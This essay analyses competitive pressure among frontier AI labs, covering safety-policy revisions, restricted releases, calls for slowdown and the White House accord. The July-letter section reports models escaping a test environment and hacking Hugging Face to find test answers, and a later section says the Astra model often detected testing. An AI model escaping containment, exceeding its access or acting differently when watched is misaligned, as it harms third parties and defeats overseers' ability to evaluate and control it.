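| Date added | April 15, 2025 | February 24, 2026 | September 22, 2025 |

OpenAI listed its clause among the changes in the second version of its framework, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it the next day. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach.

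Google DeepMind added the wording about releases in the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The main text of *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, from February 2025, had a narrower provision that allowed Google to adjust its protection against theft if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that hadn't demonstrably contributed to severe risks. The current version doesn't extend the wording about releases to models that could automate AI research, but Google can still compare its protection against theft for those models with that of other labs.

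Anthropic's change was the largest. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models became more dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept that commitment, but version 3.0, which introduced the appendix on competitors, replaced it. The original commitment was never unconditional, because Anthropic had warned in the older versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

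Anthropic blamed the change on "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is more direct evidence of racing pressure than any pattern in release dates, because the company itself linked its weaker promise to its rivals. But Anthropic also had an interest in blaming competition, since a company that weakens its safety policy looks better if its rivals forced it to.

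Anthropic argues in the policy's introduction that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore changed its policy because it expected a race, not because a rival had already made the old promise impossible to keep.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows and no more, and Anthropic's clause makes that behavior a policy. OpenAI and Anthropic were too close to rank in September 2026, so either would struggle to find clear evidence that the other was far behind. Anthropic's promise to delay is therefore weakest in a close race between capable labs, where the model predicts the most danger. However, Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

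A small gap affects OpenAI's clause differently, because a rival can trigger it only by reaching the same dangerous level of capability. If open-weight models stay about four months behind, OpenAI might have grounds to lower a safeguard within months of first needing it. The requirement to stay safer than the rival would stop two labs with the same policy from repeatedly undercutting each other, but one careless developer could still lead both to relax their safeguards.

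Google's reasoning is sensible for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if people can already get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. It works less well as a rule for all labs. Once one lab has released a model with weak safeguards, every other lab can correctly conclude that its own release adds little risk, and the whole industry can end up with weak safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recognizes a similar difficulty with security, calling protection against theft a "collective-action problem".

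All three labs added these clauses when another lab led Epoch's index. This is unsurprising for Anthropic and Google, because OpenAI led most of the time. OpenAI published its clause during the 16 days in spring 2025 when Google was ahead, and regained first place the next day. The timing is striking, but the revision must have taken more than two weeks to prepare.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

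In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find software vulnerabilities by itself. It first gave the model to partners in a program called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix bugs, rather than selling access to everyone. OpenAI led the public index at the time, and Anthropic earned most of its revenue from recent models, so a simple view of racing would have predicted the widest possible release.

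The restriction seems to have helped defenders. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Other AI models could have found some of them, so the program may not account for the whole increase.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the same kind of decision, in which a lab can release a new model to everyone or give it to defenders first while attackers have only the previous generation. The paper applies this choice to five models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. It finds that the effect on welfare depends on the capability gap between defenders and attackers, not on how capable the new model is. Early access is valuable because defenders can start fixing their software before attackers are ready.

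If a rival released an equally capable model to the public, attackers could use it and the defenders' advantage would end. A lab in a close race therefore gains less from holding a model back, even if its motives are good. Anthropic's decision made more sense if it believed that nobody else would release a comparable model for some months.

That makes the case hard to classify. In the public rankings, Anthropic was a close follower that chose to wait, which contradicts the claim that short leads create racing pressure. But if Mythos Preview was well ahead of rivals' models at finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic was a leader using some of its lead for safety, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts.

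Waiting may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. The company could still use the model in its own research. It also gained business customers and raised money easily that spring, so customers and investors evidently didn't punish it much. In August 2026, after both Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back, Siegler listed some less flattering explanations, including a shortage of computing power, a wish to control spending and an attempt to shut out competitors. OpenAI's stated reason was safety. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company couldn't rule out that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities.

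These decisions show that a lab with a large prize at stake and a close rival doesn't always release as fast as it can. A danger that the lab can demonstrate, and that could harm its customers and reputation within weeks, may be a stronger reason to wait than a more distant risk of catastrophe.

### Value, capability and competition rose together

Between 2023 and 2026, the AI market grew, models improved faster and more labs got close to the frontier. Any of these changes could shorten testing and make releases more frequent, so a trend over those years can't show which was responsible.

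The problem is worse for the interaction between prize and gap, because testing it would take cases from all four combinations in the first section's table. GPT-4 is the only good example of a wide gap, and OpenAI tested it when the market was still small. Nearly all the later cases combine a large market with a narrow gap. There is no example of a lab with a year's lead in a market as large as that of 2026, and there are few of labs competing closely for a small one. The larger prize, the narrower gap, both together or better testing tools could therefore explain why testing periods since then have been shorter than GPT-4's seven months.

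Comparing decisions within one lab at one time avoids some of these difficulties, because the lab's technology and finances are the same for all its products. When Altman declared the code red at OpenAI, he moved people towards ChatGPT, the company's main business, where Google had just become a serious threat, and away from advertising and shopping, where OpenAI had less to lose immediately, as the central claim predicts. But ChatGPT had both the larger existing business and the closer rival, so this comparison can't show whether he would have done the same if only one of these had been true.

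## The attempts to slow development in 2026

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several frontier labs said that AI development should slow down. The market was larger than ever, and OpenAI and Anthropic were too close to rank. If a large market and a narrow gap between competitors create strong racing pressure, these labs should have found it very hard to slow down.

A lab has more reason to hold back if winning becomes less valuable, if the gap between labs changes in a way that rewards waiting, or if it can easily catch a rival that cheats. Announcing an intention to slow down changes none of these conditions, but it can still help in a stag hunt, where each lab races mainly because it expects the others to.

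### The July employee letter

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that OpenAI thinks the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

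A week later, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the danger of AI speeding up its own development. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is testimony from inside the labs that racing pressure exists, though it doesn't show how much comes from market value and how much from short leads. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace.

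The statement later gained more than 1,300 signatories, according to IFP, an American think tank. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement.

The letter was not binding, and its signatories requested the means to slow down, not a slowdown, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Some signatories had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

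The letter therefore changed only stated intentions. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, thought it was valuable for establishing common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows everyone else is worried too. That could be a first step towards an agreement if the race is a stag hunt, but it would help little if the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

### Amodei's September essay

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for labs to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to contribute so much to AI research that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He also feared that, within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

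Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each lab gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination between labs would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

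Such evaluators, which Fudenberg and Koh also suggest, could make cheating easier to detect, but they can't make a lab slow down.

Sam Altman agreed that labs needed to pace development and said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." He later said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

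Musk's version might protect the public from misuse, but it would leave labs racing in private, where a joint slowdown is harder to sustain.

### The White House accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On September 29, he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

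The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the one-page document. Each company promised four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports

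Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories wrote only that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. The accord also names no common auditor or standard testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so one company's audit could be much stricter than another's.

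*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the accord as a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

If companies keep their promises, outsiders will find it easier to detect weak safeguards. But the accord did not change the market value at stake or the size of the labs' leads. It also sets no limit on speed, so Gan expected it to slow labs very little.

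### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

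After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all forecast that AI able to replace a lab's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless labs slowed down substantially. The one who expected the fastest progress had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 percent. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that the forecast should move earlier, but puts the chance of it happening in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

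METR's estimate did not oblige Anthropic to do anything, but it gave rivals an independent indication of how fast the company was moving. This could help a joint slowdown, which requires rivals to be able to see Anthropic slow down. It could also increase racing pressure, because a rival that learns Anthropic has doubled its pace may hurry to keep up. In the contest models, closely matched firms also work harder as the finish approaches, and the new forecasts moved the expected finish earlier.

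Detection was also incomplete. The public version of the report omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it because it might help other developers speed up. The information most useful for checking on a rival may also help a lab copy that rival.

### Anthropic's November delays

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19. Eleven days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he described several steps the company had taken by itself:

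- It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it acquires its basic abilities.
- It will wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

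Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic wanted to make the model harder to steal and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

These are actions as well as statements, but none is legally binding. Anthropic decides when its own security is good enough, and it calls the 14-day wait an experiment. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend that period. He compares this to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

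On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Either kind of limit needs a way to measure progress, and the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The measure covers models that have only been pretrained, so it could miss improvements from later training.

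The delays don't reduce the market value the labs are competing for. If Anthropic is ahead, the delays narrow its lead. A leader that waits also loses some of its lead in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and waiting benefits the leader only if the rival slows down too.

### How six weeks could become a few days

In December 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, only 5 to 7 percent of six weeks.

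The main reason to expect a small effect is that Anthropic postponed only one training run. It is still running smaller experiments and can use their results when pretraining starts. The model it begins in January should therefore be better than the one it would have begun in November. Amodei acknowledges that this work will make up for part of the delay, though by no means all of it.

Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model. If the new model would make the company's research 6 percent faster, to take an invented figure, getting it 42 days late would set the company back about 2.5 days. If it would make research 50 percent faster, the same delay would set the company back three weeks. The size of the loss depends heavily on how much better the new model is at research than the current one.

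Other labs also keep working when one slows down. A delay at Anthropic wouldn't postpone a dangerous capability that OpenAI or Google would have reached first.

By the same arithmetic, the 14-day rule will probably have little effect. If a model makes research 6 percent faster, a 14-day wait delays progress by less than one day, and a 90-day wait delays it by about five. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, suggested letting labs use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

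A delay this short also costs Anthropic little in the race. In the earlier example of a $100 billion prize and two level labs, a month was worth $1.88 billion at the lower contest sensitivity. Falling 2.5 days behind would cost only about $150 million, compared with about $2.6 billion for six weeks. The true cost is probably higher, because customers may also have to wait longer for the next Claude. The pause on releases could eventually cost more than either of the other steps, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models. But Anthropic already had a new product to sell, having released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9.

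### Were the labs afraid of a shared disaster?

Amodei's behavior is what you would expect if fear of a disaster had started to outweigh rivalry. In June, Anthropic supported a pause only if several other labs stopped too, but by November it had postponed a major training run without waiting for them. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint becomes stable once the danger is high enough, and labs had just seen their own agents break into other companies' systems.

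OpenAI also held back, pausing its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, which made its good behavior hard to interpret. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. OpenAI's concerns delayed Astra by weeks, but it released the model with that question unresolved.

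Google shows less sign of slowing. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Supporting the September essay didn't keep Google from releasing several models that autumn. But Google must have been developing them long before, and it released them all before Amodei's second essay, so they don't show how it will respond to Anthropic's delay.

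Amodei also argues that caution can help a lab compete. He tells new employees who joined because of a safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the leading lab, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could set an example from second place. He also considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low, so he doubts that spreading them is worth speeding up the field.

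### Was it only talk?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the case for cynicism about the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see pretraining start. Anthropic had also already told investors in its October prospectus that it had postponed pretraining a new model by more than a month, and they still bought $81 billion of shares. The share price rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

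Tech Trenches accepts that the delay was probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could also confirm the start date if Anthropic let them publish it. But Anthropic seems to have given up little by delaying, so even a lab with no particular fear of disaster might have done the same for better security and good publicity.

Anthropic's earlier restraint looks like a bigger sacrifice. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He has an interest in making the loss sound large, but four months is a long time in this market.

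### Would a speed limit protect the leaders?

Some critics accept that Amodei wants a slowdown but think he wants it for commercial reasons. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to their own benefit, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that established labs can afford many lawyers and would write rules that keep newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would enforce those rules.

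A common slowdown could suit a lab near the front. In Gan's model, it reduces the danger without changing any lab's chance of winning, and a lab with a good chance has the most to protect. Amodei also supports measures against distillation and tighter controls on chip exports to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Both would make American labs' leads last longer, which could increase racing pressure among those labs if there were no accompanying speed limit.

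Other parts of the plan don't fit this explanation well. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company looking for protection would normally ask for the opposite. If Congress copied Anthropic's own waiting rule, the wait would apply only to models that advance the frontier, so it would hold back the leader more than the labs trying to catch up.

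Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. The AI Futures Project admits that a government could punish a company it disliked by misusing a system based on expert judgments of risk. It thinks simpler rules, such as requiring every lab to use 70 percent of its computing power to serve customers, would be harder to abuse.

### Would slowing down help China?

Trump's main objection was that America had to win. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He opposes a complete pause because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first, and he says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

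The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. Chinese labs get much of their progress from distilling American models and using American discoveries, so they would slow down too. America could also speed up again if China came close. Better security strengthens the case for slowing down, because a lab that races ahead with weak protection may lose its model to Chinese spies soon after finishing it.

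By these estimates, a six-week halt by every American lab would use up about an eighth of the available time. A delay at Anthropic alone uses up less, because OpenAI and Google keep advancing the American frontier. The China objection is therefore a poor argument against what Anthropic has done so far, but a serious one against a slowdown of several years that China doesn't join.

China's reaction gave little reason to expect it to participate soon. Chinese officials dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. However, the White House later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline can't be used to verify a slowdown, but it lets the two governments discuss accidents before either assumes the worst.

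### What each explanation predicts for 2027

| Explanation | What should happen in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Fear outweighs rivalry | Anthropic extends its delay if security isn't ready; OpenAI and Google accept similar waits before any law requires them |
| The promises are cheap talk | Pretraining starts in January whatever the state of security; the 14-day wait never grows; outsiders can't confirm any dates |
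| Leading labs want to limit rivals | They support costly licensing and limits on distillation, but oppose rules that restrict their own research |
| Slowing helps China | Chinese labs close the gap while American labs wait, and Washington rejects a speed limit |

A January start would reveal little by itself, because Anthropic might have finished its security work. The evaluators' reports should be more informative, if the labs let the evaluators say whether that work was complete. If American labs release fewer of their best models and Chinese labs also slow down, then Chinese labs did depend on American models, and the China objection becomes weaker.

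Anthropic would face the clearest test if OpenAI or Google took a substantial lead while it was waiting. Its safety policy lets it end some promised delays once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, and its new shareholders would probably want it to catch up. If it still waited, that would be strong evidence that fear can outweigh the pressure created by a large prize and a close rival.
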